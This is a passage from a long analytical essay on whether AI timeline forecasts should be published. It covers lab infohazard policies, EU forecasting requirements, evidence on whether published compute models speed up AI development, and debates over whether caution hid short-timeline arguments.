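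He also gave practical reasons. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous, and said they thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time. But he expected substantial drawbacks, because MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get criticism from other scientists and show donors that its work deserved support.

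Soares did not mention forecasts. Under his wording, a timeline model built at MIRI might count as a result and stay internal by default, but his reasons for keeping results internal don't apply well to such a model. A calculation of when a developer can afford a given amount of compute is not an insight into how minds work, although it could draw on one.

The policy did depend on timelines in another way. Soares reasoned that if AGI was very near, MIRI's insights would have little time to influence how companies build AI, so publishing them would be less risky. Many at MIRI thought short timelines were at least plausible, but staff disagreed with one another, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon. He gave no dates or probabilities, and wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why".

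In July 2022, Conjecture, an AI safety company founded that year, published a much more detailed set of rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* classes projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Named groups, such as another safety organisation, may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. A private project can become public only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, among others, as trusted outsiders.

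Conjecture limited access even among its own staff because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each of 30 people keeps every secret with probability p, and they act independently, the chance that nothing leaks is p³⁰. That is 74 percent if p is 99 percent, 21 percent if p is 95 percent, and 4 percent if p is 90 percent.

Conjecture also specified penalties for leaking. Staff were to sign non-disclosure agreements, and anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior managers, would be fired. Between organisations, it relied on reputation, because it thought the field of AI alignment was small enough that a person known for leaking would never recover their standing.

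The policy covers only information that could directly increase AI capabilities, and explicitly leaves out risks to the company's reputation. Conjecture describes such information as accelerating "AGI timelines", by which it means bringing AGI closer, not publishing a date for it. The policy would therefore not cover Cotra's two reasons for caution or a model built from public data on chip prices and training budgets.

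But it could restrict parts of a timeline model indirectly. Suppose an employee estimated the future rate of algorithmic progress from a secret technique for training networks faster. Everything related to a secret project is secret by default, so the employee couldn't publish that rate unless the project's members had agreed. Conjecture's examples of hazardous information also include the company's interest in an already published technique, because revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique. An employee might therefore break the rules by arguing in public that AGI was near because a known method was very promising.

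### Confidentiality at AI companies, and a European exception

AI companies have similar rules for publishing research. Anthropic staff have described a case-by-case procedure in which no research area is assumed safe to publish. They weigh the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI, and send difficult cases to a formal infohazard review.

Ordinary commercial confidentiality, which covers compute budgets and unpublished algorithms, probably matters more for forecasts. It is enforced through employment and contract law, so the penalties are much stronger than a forum's disapproval, and they apply whether or not publication would harm the world.

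These restrictions can extend to independent forecasters. Epoch AI was considering testing companies' models before release, which would give it early data on capabilities, but hesitated because a non-disclosure agreement might stop it from sharing what it learned. Its work on FrontierMath had already caused a similar problem. OpenAI commissioned the benchmark, and Epoch AI disclosed this only to contributors who asked. It later called that a mistake and promised to name the funder of every future benchmark on release. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists its larger donors and its partners, and discloses that it invests some of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. These disclosures are useful to readers of its forecasts, but the page has no rule about when to withhold a forecast.

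The European Union has gone some way towards requiring companies to make forecasts. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. That category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

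Under the code's Measure 1.1, a company defines risk tiers and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must justify the estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

But this estimate is mainly for the European Commission's AI Office, not the public. Companies give the office their full safety framework but publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information from the summary. The estimate is also narrower than an AI timeline, because it concerns one company's next dangerous capability rather than the transformation of the economy. Its written justification need not be a model that anyone could rerun.

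Signing the code is voluntary. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital rules, lists 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement of the obligations the code covers. A company that doesn't follow the code still has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

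The signatories have discussed going further. At the third meeting of the taskforce that the AI Office set up for them, they considered how to estimate when AI systems might reach riskier levels of capability. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one option was to combine several companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. This could partly solve the confidentiality problem, since a combined figure needn't reveal any one company's plans, but it would also hide the assumptions on which the companies differ. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the next meeting, on 17 July, covered copyright and the monitoring of models after their release. It isn't clear whether the companies will produce a joint forecast, or whether it would be made public.

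### What people expect of each other

Where no employer or regulator is involved, authors and moderators have to judge for themselves. "Are we in an AI overhang?", a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, used rough calculations to argue that large companies could already afford to train far bigger models than they had so far. An overhang here is a stock of affordable but unused compute that would allow a sudden jump in capabilities. The argument has the same components as a compute-based timeline model and points to an early date.

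A LessWrong moderator wanted to feature the post, which meant sending it to more readers, but worried that promoting the idea might encourage AI companies to act on it. The moderator featured it after thinking it over and talking to several people, and explained why when a reader asked.

Many people in machine learning already held the view, so keeping quiet would change little, but a good write-up could help people coordinate. The post also stressed safety more than the post likely to follow it would. It had already found an audience elsewhere, and featuring it would mostly reach readers who cared about safety.

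This was one person's judgement about one post. The moderator was not applying a written test and could influence only how many more people saw the post, not whether the author published it. The last reason would also be awkward as a general rule, because any post that had already spread widely would count as safe to promote, whatever it contained. The hardest decision would fall on the first author to write an argument down, who usually has the least help in deciding.

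Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) describes a wider expectation against sharing such information. Christiano himself favoured publishing what tests reveal about the abilities of AI systems. He wrote at the request of ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, and expected his position to be controversial among effective altruists. He had found the belief that measuring general capabilities might do harm to be widespread mainly among people worried about an AI takeover, but he wrote that the arguments against sharing had "mostly not been laid out explicitly".

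Christiano was writing about test results rather than forecasts, but the two are closely related. The AI Futures Project built its timeline model on METR's later measurements of time horizons, which it couldn't have done if METR had kept them private. When ARC Evals published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out the transcripts and the details of the systems it had built around the models. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share much more of this.

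This kind of expectation works through reputation. In 2025 the Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Afterward, a critic argued that people who use what they learn in such a collaboration to profit from faster AI badly damage trust, and that safety-minded groups should be more careful about whom they hire. An Epoch AI employee replied that this would lead to an intellectual bubble. If employers took the critic's advice, forecasters would have a career reason to be careful about what they publish and whom they work with, even without a rule.

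It is unclear how many people hold the expectation. Christiano's impression, which was not based on a survey, was that most researchers who think about AI safety supported sharing information about capabilities, and possibly most effective altruists did too. He said he would grow more sceptical of sharing if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it, because he didn't think small groups should act alone against the consensus on a risk. A forecaster who accepts that principle can't easily apply it to a timeline model, because nobody seems to have asked people in the community what they think.

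## The case for withholding, and whether published models speed up AI development

Forecasters who withhold a timeline model because they fear it would speed up AI have rarely argued their case at length. The strongest version of that case combines a general theory of dangerous information with arguments scattered across forum threads.

### How true information can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, classified the harms that true information can cause, partly by what kind of information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be enough to guide a well-prepared developer without detailed data. Even a demonstration that something is possible makes others more likely to try it. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws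 attention to information that is already public. A person who wants to do harm must search through a huge number of options, and public discussion shows which ones are promising.

Attention hazards matter most for compute-based models, which mostly use public data. Bostrom argues that publishing information that is already public can still do harm, because each new discussion makes an idea more prominent. He also describes evocation hazards, in which a vivid account affects people in a way that a dry one wouldn't. On that view, a scenario such as *AI 2027* could be riskier than the spreadsheets behind it.

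His other categories describe types of harm. The main worry about AI forecasts is what he calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge leads to technology with bad consequences, even if nobody intends them.

Bostrom catalogued these harms but did not estimate how common or serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of information. He also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people who notice them may infer that the idea is valuable. His definition covers only true information, but a mistaken model could also attract money or start a race if people believed it.

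### Revealing a technique

Suppose a forecaster expects AI early because two existing methods would work very well together. Explaining the forecast means naming the methods. Publishing that explanation speeds up AI only if the combination works, a developer reads about it and tries it, and developers would not soon have found it anyway.

A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, made this argument in the LessWrong comments on a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor. The employee compared the situation to early discussion of whether nuclear weapons were possible. Scientists might have had private information on that technical question, including intuitions from their own experiments, so open discussion would have had downsides and secrecy was sensible. The employee conceded that secrecy has downsides too. Somebody may already have tried the combination and failed, and a forecaster who tells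 nobody won't find out. Private discussion can correct some of these mistakes.

Another participant agreed that naming a technique was risky, but said a forecaster could leave it out and still publish the probability distribution. The forecaster could also say how much of the forecast depends on undisclosed technical reasons, and publish the rest of the reasoning, such as historical base rates. The same person pointed out that predictions about AI are usually wrong, and that revealing a secret insight does less harm the more likely it is to be mistaken.

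The MIRI employee thought that even a partial disclosure can hint at what is being withheld. The United States had justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, though the figures obviously didn't support this. According to the employee, the Soviet Union inferred that the shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready for it. Similarly, a forecaster who announces short timelines for undisclosed technical reasons invites rivals to work out those reasons. But this hint is far less useful than the name of the technique, and AI developers are already looking for better techniques.

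A compute-based model rarely names a technique. Cotra's includes a halving time for the compute that algorithms need, but doesn't specify which discoveries will produce the improvement. The exception is a rate estimated from an unpublished method, which Conjecture's policy would keep secret. A closer nuclear parallel would be an estimate of how much uranium a bomb needs. A government couldn't learn how to build a bomb from that estimate, but could use it to judge whether it has the resources to try.

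### Giving investors a price

The compute requirement does the same for investors, because it can be turned into a sum of money. The argument that this speeds up AI has several premises:

1. Investors think transformative AI is further away or more expensive than the model implies.
2. They hear of the model and believe it.
3. They spend more on AI than they otherwise would have.
4. The extra money pays for larger training runs or more research, instead of going to companies that only build products on existing models.
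5. The faster progress is not cancelled out by slower progress later.

Whether the first premise holds depends on the model's result. In the toy example, the required 10³¹ FLOP would have cost 100 trillion dollars in 2020, more than any investor could have paid. If the requirement were 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have cost ten billion dollars, which a large company could afford. A model therefore encourages investment only if its estimated cost is lower, or its date earlier, than investors expected. Cotra's median of 2052 would hardly have made anyone rush, though her 8 percent chance by 2030 might have interested an investor who had never considered the possibility.

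### Convincing rivals that a race is on

A government that learns AI is near may conclude that it must build it before its rivals do. Unless it also becomes convinced that the technology is dangerous, it has a reason to hurry and to spend less time on safety. Its rivals see this and hurry too. Bostrom gives a military version of the problem, in which a country that is far ahead in conventional weapons may harm itself by inventing a fission bomb early, because others will copy it and future wars will be more destructive.

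The clearest example in AI is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the first country to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that leaders who believed this could justify almost anything to win, such as nationalising AI companies or restricting the role of foreign researchers. Kannegieter thought the 2027 date was much too early, but even a wrong date could start a race if leaders believed it.

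A forecast published without its model can start a race just as well as one published with it, and possibly better, because a date is easier to repeat than a spreadsheet. A forecaster who publishes "2030" but withholds the calculation has therefore done little to prevent a race.

The parts of a compute-based model differ in how they could speed up AI development:

| Part of the model | Reveals a technique | Encourages investment | Encourages a race |
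|---|---|---|---|
| Compute required | No | Yes, because it implies a price | Only if the price is within reach |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Only if it comes from an unpublished method | Somewhat, because it shows how fast the price falls | Hardly |
| Affordable compute | No | Hardly, because large investors know their own budgets | Somewhat, if it shows who is ahead |
| Date | No | Yes, if earlier than expected | Yes, if earlier than expected |

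Withholding only the compute requirement would not work, because readers can calculate it from the other three parts. In the toy example, they can multiply twelve years by 0.58 OOM a year to get the gap of about seven OOMs, and from that the requirement of 10³¹ FLOP.

### The exchange over training-run lengths

Epoch AI's *The longest training run* (2022) is a useful test, because it comes closer to practical advice for developers than a timeline model does. It asks how long a developer should train a model that has to be ready by a deadline T. A developer who starts later can buy better chips but has less time to use them. If the compute a dollar buys grows at rate g, a run that starts at time S gets

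compute per dollar = (T − S) × H₀ × e^(gS)

where H₀ is the computing speed that a dollar bought at time zero. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero shows that the best length, T − S, is 1/g. With better hardware alone, g is about 0.28 a year and the best run lasts about three and a half years. Better algorithms are another reason to wait. They raise g to about 0.82, which shortens the best run to 1.2 years. Epoch AI concluded that runs would probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because a longer one would lose to a competitor that started later.

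A reader asked why Epoch AI had published its analysis of the optimal length of training runs, since it seemed likely to help developers plan them. Epoch AI gave three reasons. First, the result suggested that no very capable model would emerge by surprise after years of secret training, which is useful for people worried about the risks to know. Second, Epoch AI had found that the lengths of real training runs weren't far from the optimum. Third, developers of large runs had very likely optimised the length already, so the result would do little to advance the frontier. A commenter agreed that the result was better public than private.

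A student mentored by an Epoch AI researcher then tested the model, and the results cast doubt on the second and third answers. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* (2023) used data on 95 training runs, the longest of which lasted six months. On average, developers used chips that were two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the compute they got per dollar. Longer runs also got much more compute per dollar, so developers could have gained by training longer. People associated with EleutherAI, a group that builds openly available models, told the student that they and other researchers didn't generally choose run lengths this way.

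If developers weren't already optimising run length, they could have learned something new from the formula. Taken at face value, it implies that with g at 0.82, a three-month run gets only about 45 percent as much compute per dollar as a run of the best length. A developer who switched would get more than twice as much compute for the same money, which is worth about seven months of progress at the toy example's rates.

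But developers don't seem to have followed this advice. In a later comment on the test, an Epoch AI researcher reported that run lengths had grown by about 30 percent a year over the previous decade and that large runs often took up to 90 days. The researcher believed that developers mostly weigh improvement during training against the attention and market share lost by releasing late. Epoch AI has since estimated that run lengths grow by about 40 percent a year and will reach the longest useful length, now 8.6 months, around May 2027. The difference between 30 and 40 percent may come from different data. To show that the post changed what developers do, someone would need to find a break in the trend after August 2022, which isn't possible with the student's data because they consist largely of earlier runs.

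Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, answered the general question less confidently two years later. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked whether Epoch AI's research would speed up AI development. Sevilla said it would to an extent, because understanding AI better helps people build it, but that companies already knew much of what Epoch AI published. Filan later suggested that outsiders who concentrate on forecasting might predict AI trends better than the companies do. Sevilla partly agreed, saying that companies look at the trees while Epoch AI looks at the forest. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because if Epoch AI sees the overall trends better than the companies do, it is telling them something they don't know.

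### What developers gained from GPT-3's published details

Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies show how much developers gained from information that was much more practical than a timelines model. He studied nine language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and estimated how much their developers' publications had helped others build such models. Developers almost always published details of the training process and the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), but they published their code, data and trained models much less often.

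Cottier estimated that knowing all the hyperparameters saved about 8 percent of the compute needed to replicate such a model, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 20 percent. For GPT-3, this came to about $440,000. EleutherAI based its model's settings on GPT-3's, and Cottier's best guess was that this shortened the project by two weeks. If OpenAI had also released its training code, he thought EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner and Meta about two weeks sooner.

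The leading developers gained less from what others released. Groups such as EleutherAI and Meta published code for models like GPT-3 long after GPT-3 itself came out, and Cottier was 90 percent confident that this brought forward the leaders' next releases by no more than a month. Those companies already had their own code, and compute and talent limited them more.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, with wide ranges, but they suggest that a timeline model gives little technical help to frontier companies, since it contains neither settings nor code. The figures don't measure the effect of simply learning that GPT-3 worked. EleutherAI and Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 because OpenAI had demonstrated it, and would have done so even if OpenAI had published no details. A timeline model demonstrates much less, because it only predicts that something will work.

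Secrecy also led to a mild version of the backfiring that Bostrom warned about. The developers of two open models, Meta's OPT-175B and BigScience's BLOOM, said they released them because other companies restricted access to theirs.

### Whether forecasts move investors

When a reader questioned Epoch AI's publication policy in 2022, a staff member replied that talk about scaling was unlikely to push major companies into investing much more, because they already had huge incentives to do so. Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta has since become very large, though not all of it is for AI. They planned to spend about 725 billion dollars in 2026, up 77 percent from 410 billion in 2025, according to figures the *Financial Times* compiled after their first-quarter results.

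Suppose a published model permanently raised these companies' spending by 1 percent of this total, or 7.25 billion dollars, and the budget for the largest training run also rose by 1 percent. At the toy example's rates, TAI would then arrive just under three days sooner. The model would have to permanently double the budget to bring TAI forward by six months.

This comparison makes the investment argument look weak in 2026, but it was stronger when Cotra released her draft in 2020. AI spending was much smaller then, so any given sum made more difference, and fewer investors had heard the case for scaling. Companies may also have decided to spend the 725 billion dollars partly because of earlier forecasts, so the size of that sum isn't proof that forecasts never mattered.

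In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked why people worried about AI safety were trying to convince the public that timelines were short, since investors who believed this but didn't care about the risks might put more money into the race. The discussion seemed to be about a paper whose corresponding author replied that they had worried about this before publication, but it didn't seem to have happened. In their experience, venture capitalists who expected AI companies' revenue to soar wanted to fund start-ups that build products on existing models, because most of their funds were too small to invest in the big AI companies. The author also hadn't noticed any jump in the share price of companies such as Nvidia.

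That is some evidence against the fourth premise of the investment argument, that the money pays for larger training runs or more research. But the author acknowledged that the investors who got in touch might not be typical. The largest investors may think they have better information and never contact a researcher. Nvidia's share price is also a poor test. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so a rise of 0.1% would add billions to its value and still be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

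*Situational Awareness* is more directly linked to investment. Kannegieter reported in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner, who wrote it, was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis. This shows that forecasters can try to use their forecasts to attract investors, but not how much of the money would otherwise have stayed out of AI, or whether any of it reached companies that train frontier models. When a fund buys existing shares, its money goes mostly to their previous owners rather than the companies.

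Published data can also reach investors through other people's forecasts. Sevilla has said that both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, although he disagrees with their conclusions. A group that publishes a cautious model or dataset can't control what forecasts others build from it.

### People who expect rapid automation and want it sooner

The author in the 2025 discussion also thought that very few people sincerely believe timelines are short without finding this frightening. If so, the race and investment arguments are much weaker, because most people persuaded by a forecast would become more careful.

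The former Epoch AI staff who founded Mechanize fit this view poorly. When they announced the company, they described the abundance that automating all work could bring and wrote that they wanted to achieve it as soon as possible. According to a forum user who had listened to several of their podcasts, they believed that AI would matter enormously within a few decades, that the returns would be very large, and that the usual fears about it were overrated. So they were not relying on especially short timelines, but their detailed picture of AI's economic effects made them want to speed up AI development.

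However, Mechanize is poor evidence that publication speeds up AI development. The founders learned what they knew by doing the research, and would have learned it even if Epoch AI had kept every result secret. At least one of them had argued openly for unorthodox views on AI risk long before leaving. Critics only presumed that the company would use tests developed at Epoch AI, and others in the discussion pointed out that Mechanize might fail. To stop people like these, forecasters would have to avoid doing the research or choose their colleagues differently.

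### Christiano's case that sharing is worth the acceleration

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano conceded that information about AI capabilities could attract investment and help researchers make progress. But he made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing it were five to ten times larger than the harm from the acceleration. He believed that realistic improvements in understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

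He expected the information to change policy more than investment. The leading AI developers already know what their systems can do, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Many of these developers were also scaling up as fast as shortages of chips and trained staff allowed, so further enthusiasm would add less and less. Government action and companies' own safety rules depend a lot on whether people agree about what AI can do.

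Christiano also disputed the fifth premise of the investment argument, that later slowdowns won't cancel the faster progress. If companies make the easy improvements now, fewer remain for later. For agents built from language models, he guessed that one day of acceleration in 2023 would be followed by half a day of slowdown later, and considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. A day is also worth more when AI is powerful, because researchers can study the actual dangers and governments take them seriously. If r is the number of days that come back and v is how much more a later day is worth, the net effect of one day's acceleration is

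r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that v was 2 for technical safety research and thought it was higher for policy work. With v at 2, the result is zero if r is 0.5, a gain of 0.8 days if r is 0.9, and a loss of the whole day if r is zero.

Compute-based timeline models may be a less favourable case. Speeding up everything by one day brings AI forward by exactly one day, so r must average zero across all kinds of progress. Christiano thought it was positive for software and for investment in machine learning, but well below zero for more or better compute. If a forecast leads a company to spend more of its existing chips on a training run, some of the lost time may be regained later. If it leads companies to expand chip production, the first day of acceleration could lead to more. His ratio of five to ten also concerns test results for existing systems. A forecast for 2040 is less useful to a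 government deciding what to do now, so its benefits may be smaller.

### Evidence that could show an effect

Internal company records would be the most direct evidence of whether published models speed up AI development. If a board had planned a smaller training budget, then raised it and recorded a published timeline model as the reason, the model probably made a difference. Companies seldom release such records. Public statements are less reliable, because a chief executive who wants to spend more anyway has an incentive to cite a forecast that supports it.

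Researchers could instead look for sudden changes in funding or share prices after a forecast appears, but forecasts of short timelines tend to come out when AI is improving quickly, which attracts investment by itself. With capital spending growing by 77 percent in a year, an increase of 1 percent caused by a forecast would be almost impossible to detect. It would be better to compare companies that had read a model with companies that hadn't, but the main companies can all read anything published online. Even a clear effect might only be temporary if somebody else would have published a similar model a few months later.

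The evidence so far is consistent with published models having sped up AI development slightly or not at all. It gives little support to the claim that compute-based models have helped developers technically, but it can't rule out that some of these models encouraged investment before 2022. A forecaster who thinks AI could cause human extinction might consider even a few days' acceleration too much. By the same reasoning, they would also have to give great weight to a small chance that a published model helps a government or a safety team prepare in time.

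## Whether caution has kept the case for near-term AI out of public view

If people who expect AI soon keep their reasons to themselves, the public hears mostly from people who expect it later. Readers who defer to published forecasts then expect AI later than they otherwise would. Several people in the field say this happened in the years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody can count unpublished forecasts, so the evidence is mostly testimony.

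### Testimony from people in the field

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, claimed most directly that caution kept the case for near-term AI out of public view. In *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, a discussion he started on LessWrong before ChatGPT came out, he wrote that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, and that those who did were deliberately evasive about their arguments because they worried that spreading them could do harm. He also thought that information cascades, in which people adopt an estimate because others hold it and their agreement then persuades still more people, had made timelines longer on average, at least in his own community.

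Kokotajlo talked to many people who forecast AI, so he had probably seen this silence himself. But he gave no names or numbers, and he called it weak evidence for his claim about cascades. He also expected AGI early, and the claim gave him a way to explain why so many people disagreed. He was open about his own forecast, and in the same discussion he gave a 25 percent chance that nanobots would be taking apart large parts of the Earth by 2030.

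The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected to Kokotajlo's habit of calling 20 years or more a "long" timeline. Kokotajlo said the forecasters he respected had medians between about 2 and 40 years away. Ngo replied that outsiders could not check this, and complained of an "almost-total lack" of solid public defences of the view. He too worried about information cascades, but thought they might be making timelines shorter.

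Ngo added that he didn't know of any solid private defences either. This complicates the claim that caution kept good arguments out of public view, because a well-connected researcher would probably have heard some of them if people were sharing them privately. Either people who expected near-term AI hid their arguments even from colleagues like Ngo, or they had few good ones. His complaint is evidence that the public case was thin, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right.

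Kokotajlo's other piece of evidence was a poll in his post "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute". He had changed the settings in Cotra's spreadsheet and found that he disagreed with her most about how much compute transformative AI requires. To draw attention to that question, he described what developers might build with a trillion times more compute, and asked readers how likely this was to be enough for AGI or something similar within about five years. He asked for both their inside views and their all-things-considered views, and the inside views implied notably shorter timelines.

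This result is what one would expect if people with early dates were deferring to others with later ones. But deference alone doesn't make a community's average later. Suppose everyone publishes

published date = w × own date + (1 − w) × M

where "own date" is what a person's own reasoning implies, M is the average of all the published dates, and w is the weight each person gives to their own reasoning. Averaging both sides over the whole group gives M = w × (average own date) + (1 − w) × M, so M equals the average own date. Deference moves early forecasters later and late ones earlier by amounts that cancel out.

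The average public forecast shifts if some people stay silent. For example, if five of ten forecasters conclude by their own reasoning that AGI is 10 years away and the other five conclude that it is 40 years away, the average is 25 years. If four of the first five say nothing, the average of the remaining six is 35 years. A newcomer whose own estimate is 10 years, and who gives equal weight to the public average, will then settle on 22.5 years instead of 17.5.

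Kokotajlo's poll can't distinguish these cases, because the newcomer's all-things-considered view is later than their inside view whether or not anyone is staying silent. His respondents were also unusual. Judging by the poll, hardly anyone gave the extra compute less than an 80 percent chance of being enough, and Kokotajlo had to talk to people afterwards to find several who did. People who expect AI earlier than average will report the gap he found whenever they defer to the rest of the world.

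A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, recalled attending a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. According to the commenter, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that the risk was high.

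This is the race and investment argument for withholding, and the commenter heard it from people who were acting on it. The commenter's account is better evidence of motive than Kokotajlo's general impression, but it is one person's memory of a confidential event seven years earlier, and nobody can check it against a recording or a list of speakers. People can also want to take early dates seriously without believing them. The commenter thought this confidentiality had strongly influenced what Open Philanthropy believed and signalled, but the talk alone doesn't show that.

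### Stigma and other reasons for silence

People who expect AI soon may keep quiet about it for fear of looking foolish. Kokotajlo listed this reason separately from infohazards, noting that the broader public considers shorter timelines crazier and weirder. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, one participant described long timelines as the dominant and more respectable view among AI researchers, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed. They associated short timelines with hype and feared that another disappointment would damage the field's credibility.

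Open Philanthropy may have felt similar pressure. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post repeated a rumour that academics the foundation had interviewed about AI grants dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that staff feared being seen as close to MIRI would damage the foundation's credibility. The commenter also recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI between $0.5 million and $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure for signalling reasons. If these accounts are accurate, the foundation was protecting its reputation rather than guarding against information hazards.

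Funders can have a third motive for withholding their views, which is to keep grantees from adopting them. Another commenter had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, and once asked someone at the foundation for their opinion on a question. The person declined to answer for this reason, which the commenter found frustrating. To an outsider, the refusal would have looked just like secrecy. The same commenter avoided discussing timelines where possible because the subject polarises people and wastes time.

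These motives should lead people to hide different things. Someone worried about infohazards has most reason to hide arguments that could help or excite developers, while someone worried about stigma has most reason to hide their predicted date, mainly from outsiders. But ChatGPT weakened both motives, because it made early dates more respectable and drew so much investment into AI that one more forecast could do little extra harm. So the fact that people spoke more freely afterwards doesn't show which motive had kept them quiet.

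### Taylor's opposite complaint

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, had considered the same secrecy in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* and reached the opposite conclusion to Kokotajlo. She argued that secrecy helped sustain short timelines because nobody could check the reasons for them. She also thought that social and financial pressures were biasing opinion towards early dates. As evidence that the effect was large, she cited a survey of technology executives. According to a commenter, 73 percent of them expected the "singularity", or runaway technological progress, within ten years.

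Scott Alexander, who later wrote about Cotra's model on *Astral Codex Ten*, objected, among other things, that "scam" was the wrong word for the honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning. Taylor replied that she didn't know how consciously Bernie Madoff had lied, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way, and that such schemes often work because people stay unaware of what they are doing.

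Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but said this didn't make the opposite view true. He said most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits. Taylor replied that she hadn't argued that businesses' mistakes proved timelines were long. Another commenter said nonprofits and universities also have an incentive to exaggerate, since people who believe a technology is extremely dangerous are more likely to seek their advice.

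He also complained that Taylor had discussed only one direction of bias. He thought somebody could write a similar essay about bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party. Taylor denied that she could have written an equally compelling essay about anything. She accepted that people are also biased towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, and said one could model this along with the other distortions. She didn't estimate the size of either bias, so the exchange didn't settle which was larger.

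Some of Taylor's evidence was also weak. She had quoted AI researchers' replies to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who criticises deep learning, as signs that the field discouraged scepticism. One of them responded that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical of near-term AGI than Marcus was. Taylor added a note to her essay.

A MIRI employee noticed a different problem in Taylor's statement that she would have published a very different post, "or none at all", if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. The employee compared this to a debate about biological weapons in which Alice avoids the subject because terrorists might learn from it, and someone else publishes a post claiming that such weapons are hard to use. Alice can't reply with instructions for making a weapon, so the post goes unanswered. If timelines work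 the same way, only people who find the arguments weak will share their views.

Alice's critics are also in a difficult position, because she may be unable even to explain why the subject is dangerous, and they can then only trust her or ignore her. The participants discussed using arbiters who could hear the secret reasons and report whether they were any good. One participant doubted that the field had anyone everybody trusted, but another pointed out that two people who disagree need only one person they both trust. Even if an arbiter told the critics that an argument was sound, they couldn't calculate how much it should change a forecast.

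Taylor and Kokotajlo could both be right, because secrecy affects insiders and outsiders differently. People who hear a secret argument rarely hear the best criticism of it, so their dates may be too early, while people who never hear the argument may settle on dates that are too late. Later events support Kokotajlo more than Taylor on the second point, since AI improved much faster than most outsiders expected in 2019. Six years later, a formerly sceptical commenter in the same discussion wrote that the "AI boosters" had been "directionally correct", although "AGI" might have been the wrong description. Their secret arguments could still have been poor even if they were right about the direction.

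### Yudkowsky's challenge to Open Philanthropy

In his December 2025 post, Yudkowsky made a different charge from Kokotajlo's. He believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those at Oxford, had held badly mistaken views that controlled funding, and had publicly promoted them at the expense of "saner beliefs". His example on timelines was Cotra's model, which had a median about 30 years away. He recalled staff telling him in person that her work represented the outlook that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. If he is right, nobody needed to hide the case for early AI, because a wealthier group's promotion of its own views kept that case from being heard.

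He invited others to contradict him with evidence that, before ChatGPT, people who expected AI within 30 years or put the chance of "utter AI ruin" above 10 percent had controlled substantial funding. He would also accept evidence that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views. He wasn't interested in whether the foundation had tolerated disagreement in internal discussions or forum posts.

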